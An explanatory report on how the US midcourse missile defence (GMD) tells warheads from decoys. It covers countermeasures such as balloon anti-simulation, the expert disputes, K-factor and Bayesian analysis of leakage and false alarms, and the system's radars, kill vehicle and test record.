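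The signal loss in decibels is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so it is 400 times smaller at 10 GHz than at 0.5 GHz. The radars GMD uses for discrimination might therefore continue to track objects for part of the flight, but the echoes would fluctuate, making the objects harder to compare.

The sources disagree about how serious this threat is. The American Physical Society believes that North Korea could carry out such an attack and that it could defeat any current or planned midcourse defence. The Army Science Board was less worried, arguing that the infrared glow would be brief, that sensors in other positions could see around it, and that blocking radar would require the attacker to divert a sizeable number of weapons. They disagree partly because they considered different systems. SDI would have had many more sensors in space than GMD has. The Society's example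 also uses a larger weapon than any North Korea has tested. It estimates the largest test at 140 to 250 kilotons, so a North Korean explosion would probably affect a smaller region. Both groups thought that the effects on infrared sensors needed more study.

### Anti-simulation

A replica has to match the warhead in every property that the defence can measure. Anti-simulation makes this easier by changing the warhead. The attacker can disguise it as something easy to copy, or make the warhead and decoys look so different from one another that none looks typical.

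In the best-known version, the attacker puts the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and releases it with many empty ones. Radar waves reflect off the metal, and infrared sensors measure the balloon's skin, so knowing the warhead's exact length, spin and surface is of little use to the defence. The warhead may still warm its balloon slightly or change the way it moves. If the balloons were otherwise identical, even a small difference could reveal which one holds the warhead.

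This is why the attacker also makes the balloons different from one another. Suppose 20 empty balloons are all at 300 K and the one with the warhead is at 303 K. A sensor accurate to 1 K can find the warhead. Now suppose the balloons have different surfaces, so that an empty one is equally likely to have any temperature from 270 to 330 K. The warhead still warms its own balloon by 3 K, to somewhere between 273 and 333 K. The defence can identify that balloon with certainty only if it is hotter than 330 K, which has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Otherwise, the defence can rule out any balloon colder than 273 K, on average one of the 20 empty ones, but cannot use temperature to choose among the rest.

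The defence can no longer detect the warhead warming its balloon, because it doesn't know how warm the balloon would have been without a warhead. The sensor is as accurate as before, and the warhead still warms the balloon by the same amount.

A measurement multiplies the odds that an object is the warhead by the ratio P(measurement | warhead)/P(measurement | decoy). Between 273 and 330 K, a balloon containing a warhead and an empty balloon are equally likely to have any given temperature, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A defence that looks for the typical warhead relies on this ratio being high near some known value, but anti-simulation brings it close to 1 for almost all values.

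Variety also makes the attacker's mistakes matter less. A decoy that wobbles too much will stand out among steady warheads, but not if the attacker has given the warheads a random wobble too. The Army Science Board noted that variety could similarly hide clumsy releases, or differences caused by the season, the time of day and the sensor's viewing angle.

However, variety works only if the measurements of warheads and decoys overlap. If the decoys ranged from 200 to 250 K and the warhead was at 300 K, the defence could easily tell them apart. Each discriminant also needs its own disguise, since a mixture of paints does not hide a difference in wobble. Changing the warhead may also have drawbacks. A wobble that confuses a radar could make re-entry less accurate, which would matter more in an attack on a missile silo than in one on a city. The board wanted each form of anti-simulation judged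 separately, by what an attacker could achieve in practice without a serious penalty, and it called for experiments to find out.

### The dispute over difficulty

Sessler and colleagues concluded in April 2000 that any country capable of deploying a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the planned American defence, and they thought it could do so before the first phase of the defence was ready. In the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, one of the panel's eleven members explained that an adversary can develop some devices out of sight, so analysts have to ask what it is capable of building. The panel assumed that a country's skill with countermeasures would be consistent with its skill with missiles.

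The study assumed the defence had all the sensors and interceptors planned for 2010 or later. It still judged that the attacker had the advantage, because the defence has to commit to a design first, has the harder technical task and must work the first time. The authors relied on physics and published information, and did not believe that secret data would significantly change their conclusions. Their argument is stronger on whether a disguise is physically possible than on whether a particular country could make it work on a real missile, because calculations leave out many of the ways hardware fails.

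The Army Science Board had emphasised those failures eleven years earlier. America's own limited work on decoys had shown that they required substantial weight, volume and time. The board thought that building large numbers of decoys indistinguishable from warheads would probably be too difficult for the Soviets in their first response to SDI. It was equally sceptical of easy solutions for the defence. One proposal it reviewed would have worked only if the Soviets had kept the wobble of their warheads distinctly different from that of their replicas.

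Some of the board's objections apply less to a small attack. A country that fires a few missiles at cities does not need thousands of decoys, and GMD has no interceptors in orbit that could attack a bus during a slow release. An attacker who encloses the warhead in a balloon also does not have to copy the warhead's shape and spin, although the balloons still have to inflate and separate properly. The board agreed with the critics that the defence has to commit first. It estimated that the defence would take about ten years to build and that the Soviets might need less time to develop decoys. They could therefore wait until the American design was settled before revealing anything.

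In 2025, the American Physical Society reached much the same conclusion as the Sessler study. Its report is only partly independent confirmation, because the physicist Steve Fetter worked on both and the report cites the Sessler study on how well balloons can imitate a warhead.

The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the National Academies review ordered by Congress, gave a more hopeful assessment of the defence. It warned against "overstating the ease" with which an attacker could turn a theoretical countermeasure into a working one. American and British efforts to develop reliable decoys during the Cold War had mixed success. An attacker would also need extensive tests to be confident in its devices, and the United States might be able to observe those tests and learn how to defeat the devices. A commentary in SpaceNews, a trade newspaper, cited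 the review against critics who had called countermeasures "simple and cheap". Critics answer that an attacker can test a balloon indoors, though an indoor test cannot reproduce a whole flight. An attacker who wants to keep its methods secret therefore has to accept less confidence that they will work.

### The proposal for a longer look

The National Research Council proposed that radars and interceptors observe the threat cloud together for more than 100 seconds. X-band radars (wavelength about 3 cm) would begin tracking soon after the missile's engines stopped, measuring the position, length and motion of each object. The defence would launch an interceptor before it knew which object was the warhead. As the interceptor approached, its infrared telescope would measure changes in each object's temperature while the radars kept tracking. The radars and interceptor would exchange data throughout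 the flight, so the interceptor could select its target using both sets of measurements.

If the first interceptor failed, the next would start with all the information the first had gathered. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Coyle, 2013) describes the council's example of a missile fired from the Middle East at the United States. Interceptors launch 190, 526, 772 and 1,411 seconds after the missile does, and the missile would reach its target at about 2,050 seconds. The council thought that a countermeasure that fooled the first interceptor would often stop working before a later one arrived. It suspected that the existing system did not use this approach because its planners were reluctant to fire before they were confident about what was in the cloud.

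A longer look would help most if the objects changed in different ways during the flight. For example, a shroud may leak heat, or a replica's wobble may gradually become obvious. But in the balloon example, measuring the same steady temperatures for 100 seconds would add almost nothing, because it would only make the readings more precise and they were already precise enough. The defence would need to find another property that the attacker had failed to disguise. The council's case therefore depends on how many such properties remain and how large the differences are. Its detailed analysis of discrimination is in a classified appendix.

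The plan also required five new X-band radars and a larger kill vehicle with a better sensor. Lewis and Postol (2012), in *Ballistic Missile Defense*, argued that the proposed radars were far too small for discrimination. Size matters because a radar needs a stronger echo to measure an object's fine details than to follow its path. Wright (2012), in *Garwin Comments on National Academies’ Missile Defense Report*, found their argument convincing. All three men had worked on the Sessler study, so this largely continued the same dispute. Coyle, who later contributed to the American Physical Society's report, objected instead that the council had not explained how to achieve effective discrimination, though he acknowledged that nobody had asked it to.

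The American Physical Society accepts that a system of this kind could distinguish warheads from decoys better than GMD does. But it points out that extra interceptors help little if they are all subject to the same error. If the defence has chosen an empty balloon and nothing later corrects the choice, the second interceptor will miss the warhead too.

The National Research Council hoped only that its design would provide adequate discrimination and a reasonable chance of staying generally ahead of the attacker. Collina writes in *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense* that the panel's answer to whether the system would work was that "it depends" on what each side builds and how much it knows about the other. The council also found that the United States had become less able to answer the question. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the American programme, had ended most of its analysis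 of infrared data from past flights. When the council asked for the original measurements, the agency did not seem to know where they were. The council had to track down the people who had worked on the MSX satellite, whose funding had stopped several years earlier.

### What is known about national programmes

Records of real decoys in flight would be better evidence than either side's arguments, but few are public. In 1989 the Army Science Board believed that the Soviet Union had no decoys in service and had done little flight testing. Soviet missiles had released chaff, broken up parts of their buses and dropped objects that did not look like warheads on radar. The Soviets had also experimented with different coatings and with putting a warhead inside a cylindrical canister. The board thought almost none of this would be very effective against SDI. However, the United States could see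 little of what happened on the Soviet Union's inland test range, where the board expected the Soviets to test new decoys first. Most of the Soviet decoys in American plans were therefore guesses, based on what American engineers would have built.

According to the American Physical Society, US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that Russia and China had worked on countermeasures for decades and were probably willing to sell the technology. The agencies predicted that countries such as North Korea would probably have their own countermeasures by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles. They had in mind fairly simple methods, including chaff, jammers, broken-up rocket stages, radar-absorbing materials and plain balloons.

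About ten years later, the US government stopped developing an interceptor with several kill vehicles because it did not expect new threats in the next few years to have decoys sophisticated enough to defeat existing defences. The National Research Council had reservations about how that decision was working out. The government has since returned to the idea, and the next GMD interceptor is supposed to carry more than one kill vehicle.

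The American Physical Society reports that Russia has announced a large new missile, Sarmat, which can carry many warheads and various devices to help them get through American defences. In 2019 the US Defense Department listed decoys, chaff, jamming and thermal shielding among the technologies that China was developing. An announcement or a development programme does not show how well a device works. Both countries are also developing gliding warheads, which can manoeuvre instead of following the predictable path of a coasting object.

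North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017. It has also shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which on a long-range missile could produce debris with radar echoes similar to a warhead's. It tested short-range missiles with manoeuvring warheads in 2019, and longer-range missiles with gliding warheads from 2021. As of February 2025, it had not demonstrated either kind of warhead on an intercontinental missile.

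The most direct evidence that North Korea is working on decoys comes from June 2024, when it claimed to have tested a missile with three separately guided warheads and a decoy. Judging by South Korean military video, the test probably failed. The American Physical Society takes the attempt as proof that North Korea is committed to developing decoys. That seems reasonable, but a test that probably failed is little evidence of whether the decoys would work. The society bases its belief that North Korea already has some countermeasures partly on the intelligence agencies' 1999 prediction, and acknowledges that the details of what the country has built are not public.

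## From measurements to a decision to fire

However an attacker hides the warhead, the defence ends up with measurements of temperature, length, spin rate and brightness for each object in the threat cloud. The Army Science Board expected such measurements to give "degrees of maybe", since sensors make errors, objects of the same type vary, and the defence has limited time to watch them. But the defence must either fire an interceptor or not, so someone has to decide how suspicious an object must look before the defence shoots at it. In practice, people make much of that decision years earlier, when they write the rule into software.

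### Leakage and false alarms

The defence can mistake a warhead for a harmless object and not shoot at it, which engineers call leakage. It can also mistake a decoy or a piece of debris for a warhead and waste interceptors on it, which they call a false alarm.

Suppose a computer combines all the sensor measurements of an object into one score, which is higher the more the object resembles a warhead. The defence fires at every object that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means it misses fewer warheads but uses more interceptors on decoys, and raising it does the opposite. Even with the best possible score, changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once if the measurements stay the same.

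A low threshold for firing reduces the risk of missing a warhead that could destroy a city, but it also wastes more interceptors on decoys, leaving fewer for later warheads. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1994 article from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, therefore tie the threshold to the stock of interceptors. If an attack contains M warheads and N decoys, and each interceptor always destroys its target, the defence sets the threshold so that M(1 − P_L) + N·P_FA equals the number of interceptors. P_L is the share of warheads that leak through, and P_FA is the share of decoys that cause false alarms. To use this rule, the defender needs some idea of how many warheads and decoys are still to come.

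A radar searching an empty sky must likewise distinguish a faint echo from random noise. Engineers understand noise well enough to reduce false alarms to one in 100 million by raising the detection threshold. Weiner and Rocklin thought such low rates were unattainable with decoys, because the link between an object's physical properties and sensor measurements is not understood well enough or repeatable enough.

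### From a measurement to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an object is the warhead, given a measurement x:

P(warhead | x) = P(x | warhead)·P(warhead) / [P(x | warhead)·P(warhead) + P(x | decoy)·P(decoy)]

P(warhead) is the probability, before the measurement, that the object is a warhead. P(x | warhead) and P(x | decoy) describe how often a warhead and a decoy would produce that measurement. For example, if there is one warhead among 20 decoys and a reading is 90 times as likely to come from a warhead as from a decoy, the odds that the object is the warhead start at 1 to 20 and become 90 to 20, or an 82 percent chance. With 200 decoys, the same reading would give a 31 percent chance. An attacker who adds decoys therefore makes every measurement less conclusive, even if the sensors and the original objects are unchanged.

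Engineers call the 90 in this example a likelihood ratio, the same ratio that anti-simulation brings close to 1. Weiner and Rocklin show that, for a given stock of interceptors, firing at the objects with the highest likelihood ratios minimizes the average number of warheads that get through. This is true for any number of discriminants and any pattern of variation, as long as the defender knows both probabilities. These probabilities have to come from test flights, intelligence or calculation, and the earlier failures to predict the infrared brightness of American test objects show how wrong a calculation can be.

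### The K-factor

Engineers often summarise a discriminant with a single number, the K-factor. It is the difference between the average measurements for warheads and decoys, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely objects of one type vary. If warheads average 300 degrees, decoys average 294, and both have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, K is 3.

The K-factor is most useful when the measurements of warheads and decoys both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation. K alone then determines the leakage rate at each false-alarm rate. At K = 0 the two curves coincide and the defence can only guess. If an object's measurement is x standard deviations above the decoy average, its likelihood ratio is e^(Kx − K²/2). At K = 3, an object whose measurement equals the warhead average has a ratio of e^4.5, or 90, as in the example above.

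### One warhead and 20 decoys

Suppose a missile releases one warhead and 20 decoys, and the defence accepts 5 percent leakage. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of values are more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The threshold must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations below the average warhead, or K − 1.645 standard deviations above the average decoy. The false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(K − 1.645), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

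The table assumes that the defence fires four interceptors at each object above the threshold. Four is the lower end of the range that the American Physical Society gives for GMD.

| K | False-alarm rate | Decoys shot at, on average | Interceptors per missile | Interceptors for ten missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 7.2 | 33 | 327 |
| 3 | 8.8% | 1.8 | 11 | 108 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.2 | 4.5 | 45 |

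GMD has 44 interceptors, which would be enough for one such missile at K = 2, four at K = 3, and nearly all ten at K = 4. Without any discrimination, the defence would need about 80 interceptors for a single missile. These are averages, and a particular attack can be worse. At K = 3, for example, there is about a 9 percent chance that four or more of a missile's 20 decoys will score above the threshold.

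The threshold in this example is also low. At K = 3, an object that only just reaches it has about a 3 percent chance of being the warhead, yet the defence would still fire four interceptors at it. Even with this low threshold, each warhead has a 5 percent chance of scoring below it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten warheads score above the threshold is 0.95 to the power of 10, or 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of attacks, the defence fails to fire at one or more warheads.

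A country that wants an 80 percent chance of recognising all ten warheads can allow only 2.2 percent leakage for each. It would then need about 58 interceptors for the ten missiles at K = 4 and 168 at K = 3, not counting extra interceptors to cover misses.

If the defence knows that each missile carries exactly one warhead, it can compare the objects with one another and choose the most warhead-like, instead of using a threshold. Silberman argued for this method in *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1998 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory about shorter-range missiles with a single warhead and interceptors that could hit only one object. For one warhead among 20 decoys, with the same normal distributions, the method picks the warhead about 55 percent of the time at K = 2, 84 percent at K = 3 and 97 percent at K = 4. Firing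 at the chosen object takes only four interceptors per missile, so GMD could do this for ten missiles. But the chance of choosing correctly all ten times is 18 percent at K = 3 and 73 percent at K = 4.

The defence also benefits from seeing every object before firing at any of them. Weiner and Rocklin compared this with firing before all the objects were visible, for an attack of two warheads and four decoys against two interceptors. The defence always did better when it could see the whole attack first. But waiting leaves less time for the repeated shots that the National Research Council proposed.

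### What the 1989 goal demanded

The Army Science Board gave a rough performance goal for the first version of the SDI system. The probability of identifying a warhead in midcourse had to exceed 75 percent, and the number of false targets had to be less than 25 percent of the number of true ones. The board did not convert this into a K-factor, but the conversion is simple if the distributions are normal.

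Leakage of 25 percent puts the threshold 0.67 standard deviations below the average warhead. If there are ten decoys for every warhead, allowing one false target for every four warheads requires a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, which puts the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the average decoy. K, the sum of the two distances, therefore has to be about 2.6. With 100 decoys per warhead, the false-alarm rate has to be 0.25 percent, which puts the threshold 2.81 standard deviations above the average decoy and raises the required K to about 3.5.

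Increasing the number of decoys tenfold thus raises the required K by less than 1. This small increase, which seems encouraging for the defence, depends heavily on assuming a normal curve, which falls very quickly far from the average. If decoys with extreme values are more common than the curve predicts, adding decoys harms the defence much more.

The goal was also lenient. In the all-out attack of 10,000 warheads that the board considered, a defence with 25 percent leakage would let 2,500 pass through midcourse without firing at them. Such a defence could still be useful to the planners of SDI, who intended to attack missiles in other phases too and to concentrate on the targets they had the best chance of saving. A silo field, for example, can still serve its purpose after losing some of its silos.

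A defence of cities against a few missiles needs a much stricter standard. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) describes the requirement for the national system then in development as 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack, with four interceptors fired at each target. Wilkening took this to mean that no more than one warhead in 20 should get through, which requires destroying each warhead with a probability of about 98 percent. Even if discrimination were the only source of failure, tightening the 1989 goal from 25 percent leakage to 2 percent would raise the required K from 2.6 to 4.0 with ten decoys per warhead, and from 3.5 to 4.9 with 100.

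### Combining discriminants

A defence that cannot find one discriminant with a K of 4 may be able to combine several weaker ones. If they are independent, their K-factors add like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

K = √(K₁² + K₂² + …)

This follows because the likelihood ratios of independent measurements multiply, so their logarithms add. For a discriminant with factor K₁, the logarithm averages K₁²/2 for warheads and −K₁²/2 for decoys, a difference of K₁², and has a standard deviation of K₁. When the defence adds the logarithms from several discriminants, the difference between the averages becomes the sum of the squared factors, and the standard deviation becomes the square root of that sum. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the formula.

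Two discriminants with K = 2 combine to give K = 2.8, and four give K = 4. A weak discriminant adds little to a strong one, since K = 3 and K = 1 combine to give only K = 3.2.

Discriminants that vary together, such as measurements that all depend on an object's paint, add less than independent ones. Silberman gives a general formula that accounts for these correlations. For two equally good discriminants with a correlation of ρ, the combined K is K₁√(2/(1 + ρ)). If K₁ is 2 and the correlation is 0.5, the combined K is 2.3 instead of 2.8. At a correlation of 0.9, the second discriminant adds almost nothing.

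Silberman's own example shows how a second discriminant can help. He simulated an infrared sensor watching a warhead and the module that had steered it, for five seconds at a time. He reduced the 100 readings in each period to the average brightness, the strength of its fluctuation, and the main frequency of that fluctuation. By the strength of fluctuation alone, one of the five simulated modules could not be told apart from the warheads, but adding a second measure separated it clearly. Silberman found no errors in this small set. He used only five signatures of each object for simplicity, and wrote that a real classifier would need many more.

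A precise sensor may not have time to examine every object. Weiner and Rocklin consider one warhead and ten decoys, with a sensor that has a K of 3 but can measure only three of the 11 objects. If it picks three at random, the chance that the warhead is among them is 27 percent. They propose first using a cruder sensor to look at all 11 and choose the three most warhead-like objects. Even if the cruder sensor's K is only 1, this raises the chance to about 62 percent.

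### How the attacker chooses the mix

The examples so far fix the attack in advance, but the attacker chooses it and may know a good deal about the defence. Weiner and Rocklin treat this as a game with three moves. The defence builds a number of interceptors, I, and sensors with a certain K. The attacker, who knows the number of interceptors and may know K, then chooses M warheads and N decoys. Finally, the defence sets its threshold, τ, which the attacker doesn't know. The leakage for a given defence is

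L(I, K) = max over M and N of [min over τ of L(M, N, I, K, τ)]

Here L is the leakage of the whole system, so it includes warheads that get through because the interceptors have run out. The attacker's payload is limited by M + N/R = M₀, where M₀ is the number of warheads the missiles could carry without decoys and R is the number of decoys that can replace one warhead. The defence has to be large enough for the worst mix of warheads and decoys the attacker could choose.

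In one of the article's examples, the attacker can carry ten warheads and can replace each with ten decoys, and K is 3. Against eight perfect interceptors, the attacker does best without decoys, since ten warheads guarantee that two get through. Against ten interceptors, decoys become worthwhile. A rough calculation with the article's simplified method puts the attacker's best mix at eight warheads and 20 decoys, which gets about 0.3 warheads through on average. Against 12 interceptors, the best mix is six warheads and about 40 decoys, but only half as many warheads get through.

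A defence can also become good enough that decoys no longer help. Weiner and Rocklin examined a defence with one layer in midcourse and another near the target, whose sensors had K-factors of 2.6 and 4.0 respectively. With one midcourse interceptor for each warhead the attacker could carry, the attacker did best by replacing 18 percent of the warheads with decoys, and 1 percent of the warheads got through. With more than 1.6 midcourse interceptors per warhead, the best attack used no decoys. This result depends on decoys replacing warheads. A missile with a single warhead and spare payload can carry balloons without giving up a warhead, so its owner has little reason to leave them out.

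The attacker must also choose between a few heavy decoys with a low K and a larger number of lower-quality ones. *Computational methods for decoy discrimination and optimal targeting in ballistic missile defense*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, looks for the best trade-off within a fixed weight or volume.

The defence can buy better sensors or more interceptors. Against one warhead and ten decoys, with 10 percent leakage, it needs about seven perfect interceptors at K = 1, 3.3 at K = 2 and 1.3 at K = 3. *Boost-phase kill versus midcourse discrimination*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a large stock of interceptors as generally the cheapest and preferred solution. Weiner and Rocklin agree that more interceptors can make up for poor discrimination, but warn that this becomes expensive when discrimination is very poor. GMD's interceptors cost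 about $70 million each, according to the American Physical Society. At that price, the difference between K = 2 and K = 3 in the ten-missile example is about $15 billion.

### Why the bell curve fails against an opponent

A normal distribution describes many small accidents reasonably well, such as manufacturing differences or sensor errors, but it is a poor description of an opponent's choices. The Army Science Board warned that the attacker might control most of the variation in the signals, and called it "questionable" to use the K-factor as the only measure of how well a defence would work. The practice was common at the time. Two months after the board's report, *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense* (Cunningham, 1989) used a K-factor to represent discrimination when calculating the best way to allocate interceptors.

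K can be misleading. Suppose 18 of a missile's 20 decoys are cheap balloons that average 5 standard deviations away from the warhead, and the other two are perfect copies. The average decoy is then 4.5 standard deviations from the average warhead. The board measures K in the warhead's standard deviation, so K is 4.5, which looks excellent. At 5 percent leakage, the normal model predicts that the defence will shoot at 0.04 decoys per missile. It will actually shoot at 1.9, because it almost always mistakes both copies for warheads. Against ten missiles, the defence will need 114 interceptors instead of the 40 it expected to use.

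Weiner and Rocklin knew that decoys could come in several types. They show that a defender can convert any mixture of types into a single score with a single best threshold. In this case the full calculation would give the correct answer, but only a defender that knows the mixture can do it. An attacker who uses anti-simulation has no reason to reveal the mixture before the attack.

A wrong assumption about the warhead is even more dangerous. Suppose the defence believes that K is 4 and sets the threshold for 5 percent leakage. If the real warhead is one standard deviation closer to the decoys than expected, leakage rises to 26 percent, and if it is two standard deviations closer, to 64 percent. The decoys look as the defence expected, so the number of false alarms doesn't change, and the operators may have no sign that anything is wrong. Wilkening notes that a defender with little information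 may have to set the threshold low to be safe, and so mistake more decoys for warheads.

The board proposed simulating the physical properties of every object in detail and comparing the results with those from the K-factor. It said the simulations would be useful only if they were based on intelligence and flight tests. A K-factor is still a convenient way to estimate how many interceptors a given overlap would require, but it cannot predict how much overlap an enemy will create.

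### Why more shots do not correct a wrong choice

Firing several interceptors at an object compensates for the chance that any one misses. If each has a probability k of destroying the object and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of n interceptors destroys it is 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ. At k = 0.8, four interceptors have a 99.8 percent chance of destroying it.

But they will all miss the warhead if the defence has aimed them at a balloon. In Wilkening's model, the chance of destroying a warhead is therefore

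P(correctly classified) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

With 95 percent correct classification and k = 0.8, firing one interceptor at each object gives a 76 percent chance of destroying a given warhead. Two give 91.2 percent and four give 94.8 percent, but no number can raise the chance above 95 percent. Wilkening uses the term "common-mode failure" for an error that affects every shot, such as misclassification or a failure of detection, tracking or communication. For an 80 percent chance of stopping all ten warheads, he calculates that the combined probability of avoiding these failures must be at least 97.8 percent for each warhead, however many interceptors the defense fires.

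Extra interceptors help if the defence fires them at additional objects, because this amounts to lowering the threshold for firing. They can also help if there is time to look again between shots, but Wilkening found that this advantage shrinks as more decoys are mistaken for warheads.

Two independent layers of defence that each let 10 percent of warheads through would together let through 1 percent. But if both rely on the same wrong description of the warhead, the second may add almost nothing. A layer that works in the atmosphere is less likely to share the first layer's errors about balloons, because the air removes them. In Wilkening's example of a two-layer defence against 100 shorter-range missiles, failures common to both layers had to stay below about 0.1 percent.

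### The limit set by overlapping measurements

Better sensors can increase K, but only up to a point. Suppose warheads and decoys differ by 6 degrees on average, each type varies by 2 degrees from one object to another, and the sensor has a random error of 2 degrees. Together, the variation and the error give a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, so K is 2.1. Halving the sensor's error raises K to 2.7. A perfect sensor would raise it only to 3, because the remaining overlap between warheads and decoys comes from variation among the objects themselves.

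Where the distributions overlap, a warhead and a decoy can produce exactly the same measurements. Neither a person, however skilled or experienced, nor a computer program can tell the two objects apart from those measurements alone. At K = 3, with normal distributions, any person or program that limits leakage to 5 percent will have a false-alarm rate of at least 8.8 percent.

This limit applies to all the information in the measurements, and a summary may discard some of it. A judge who examines all 100 of Silberman's brightness readings might notice a pattern that is lost in his three summary numbers. A more skilful person or a better program could then improve on the existing rule, but once they had used everything in the readings, any further improvement would require new information, such as data from another sensor, a longer look at objects that change, or intelligence about how the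 enemy built its decoys. If a judge beats the limit in a test, someone probably supplied such information beforehand.

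## How the deployed US system picks its target, and what its tests show

GMD divides the job of choosing a target among satellites, radars, fire-control centres and the kill vehicle. Soldiers launch the interceptor, but a computer on the kill vehicle makes the final choice in roughly the last minute of flight.

### From warning to launch

Infrared satellites and forward-based radars would report a North Korean launch within about a minute. The forward radars include two TPY-2 X-band radars in Japan and those on any suitably equipped Navy ships nearby. They direct five large early-warning radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, to the right part of the sky. The early-warning radars mainly track the threat cloud, but the US Space Force is also trying to make them better at sorting the objects in it. In April and May 2025 it used simulations to test an upgrade called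 Advanced Object Classification at the Alaskan radar, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a review of fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

A command network carries the measurements to fire-control centres, which try to identify the warhead and send one or more interceptors towards points where they could meet it. As the American Physical Society describes it, the interceptor launches based on the tracking data and the radars continue to examine the cloud of objects while it flies, which saves time.

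The Missile Defense Agency rehearsed the sequence on 11 December 2023 in a test called FTG-12. TWZ's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked* reconstructs it from the agency's account. A transport aircraft released an intermediate-range target missile over the Pacific, and a TPY-2 radar began tracking it soon after the missile's engine lit. A fire-control centre in Colorado used the radar's data to direct a second, more precise radar to the target. The agency says this second radar identified the target with "enhanced discrimination software" and sent its results back to the centre. In this account, the agency does not explain how the software works or whether it learned from data.

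The interceptor then took off from California. The U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* quotes the agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, as saying that the brigade's soldiers "pull the trigger" on these launches, so it was they who decided to shoot at the missile. After the kill vehicle separated from its booster, it received updates on the target's path from the precise radar. It then used its own sensor to find the objects, and its computer chose which one to hit and steered into it.

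### The two discrimination radars

GMD has two radars whose main purpose is to tell warheads from other objects. The one used in FTG-12, the Sea-Based X-band Radar (SBX), is on a floating platform with its home port in Hawaii. Its wavelength of about 3 cm lets it measure fine detail, and it can follow a North Korean missile for much of the flight if it is already in the right place, as it was for the test. Its narrow field of view makes it unsuitable for watching several missiles at once.

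The other is the Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR), at Clear Space Force Station in Alaska. It can observe several missiles for long periods, but it works in the S-band, with wavelengths of 7.5 to 15 cm, so it resolves less detail than SBX. The American Physical Society considers GMD's sensors better suited to simple threats than to the threats assumed in independent studies. Those studies also assumed the defence had more X-band radars than it does.

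The LRDR took several years to reach service. *Missile Defense Agency cancels test of Long-Range Discrimination Radar* (Judson, 2023) describes a cancelled test that was meant to show how the radar performed against a live ballistic missile target. The Missile Defense Agency held such a test in June 2025, when the radar detected and tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which simulated an interception. In August 2025 the agency tested new LRDR functions on the ground by connecting real equipment to simulated threats. *Space Force shows off snowy new Alaska radar post* (Hughes-Castleberry, 2026) reports that the Space Force formally accepted responsibility for the radar in early December.

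The LRDR is now in daily use. DOT&E says that in the June test the radar acquired, tracked and reported the group of objects, which is a weaker finding than that it picked out the warhead. The public summary gives no error rate for discrimination, though the office planned a classified assessment for February 2026.

The Missile Defense Agency is also developing a satellite called the Discriminating Space Sensor. The agency abandoned an earlier design in 2013, after the National Research Council had judged that those satellites would be too far from the objects to help identify them. The wider Golden Dome programme held its first large tests in 2026. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson describes them as tests of software and of the links between sensors and weapons.

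### The kill vehicle's last minute

The results from the ground amount to a map of the threat cloud, with a judgment about which object is the warhead. The kill vehicle has to match this map to the objects its own sensor detects, or it may apply the judgment to the wrong object. After it leaves the booster, it can receive and analyse little data from other sensors, so it relies heavily on its own infrared measurements.

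The kill vehicle's sensor first detects the objects about one minute before impact, as points of light. It cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, a review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts this at the last one or two seconds. The sensor has a grid of 256 by 256 elements, and Wright assumes it covers about one degree of sky. At a closing speed of 10 km per second, the kill vehicle is 600 km away one minute before impact, and each element covers a patch about 41 m across. At 16 km, about a second and a half before impact, each element covers about 1.1 m, so a 2 m object spans only two elements.

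By then it is too late to change targets. The sideways distance a kill vehicle can move is half its acceleration times the square of the time it accelerates. At 4 g, the figure Wright takes from the National Research Council's outline of an advanced design, it would move only 20 m in the last second, but the objects may be hundreds of metres or even kilometres apart. To move 1 km, it would have to start accelerating about seven seconds before impact. It would then be about 70 km from the objects, and each element of its sensor would cover nearly 5 m, more than the length of the warhead.

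The computer therefore chooses among points. It measures each point's brightness in several infrared bands and how that brightness fluctuates, then looks for the point that best matches the warhead description that engineers loaded beforehand. It can also use the radar's assessment if that has arrived. Nobody could usefully check the choice against a picture of the objects, because no such picture exists until it is too late to change the choice.

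It is also hard to confirm that the interceptor hit the right target. After a collision, the evidence comes from the LRDR and 22 infrared sensors on commercial satellites. Each satellite sensor has three single-pixel detectors, which can detect the flash of impact but cannot track objects. The American Physical Society thinks these sensors might distinguish the destruction of a heavy warhead from that of a light balloon, but is less sure that they could distinguish a warhead from a piece of the rocket. A commander who waits to see the result before firing again may therefore not know whether the warhead is still coming.

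A replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, should improve the kill vehicle's communications. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, was still preparing for a design review in August 2026, after motor problems had delayed the work by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*).

### The intercept record

Published scores for GMD's flight tests differ because the people who compile them count differently. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts from 1999 to August 2021, but its table lists 11 tests with a hit and eight failures. The twelfth success is probably the second interceptor in a March 2019 test, in which the agency fired two at one target.

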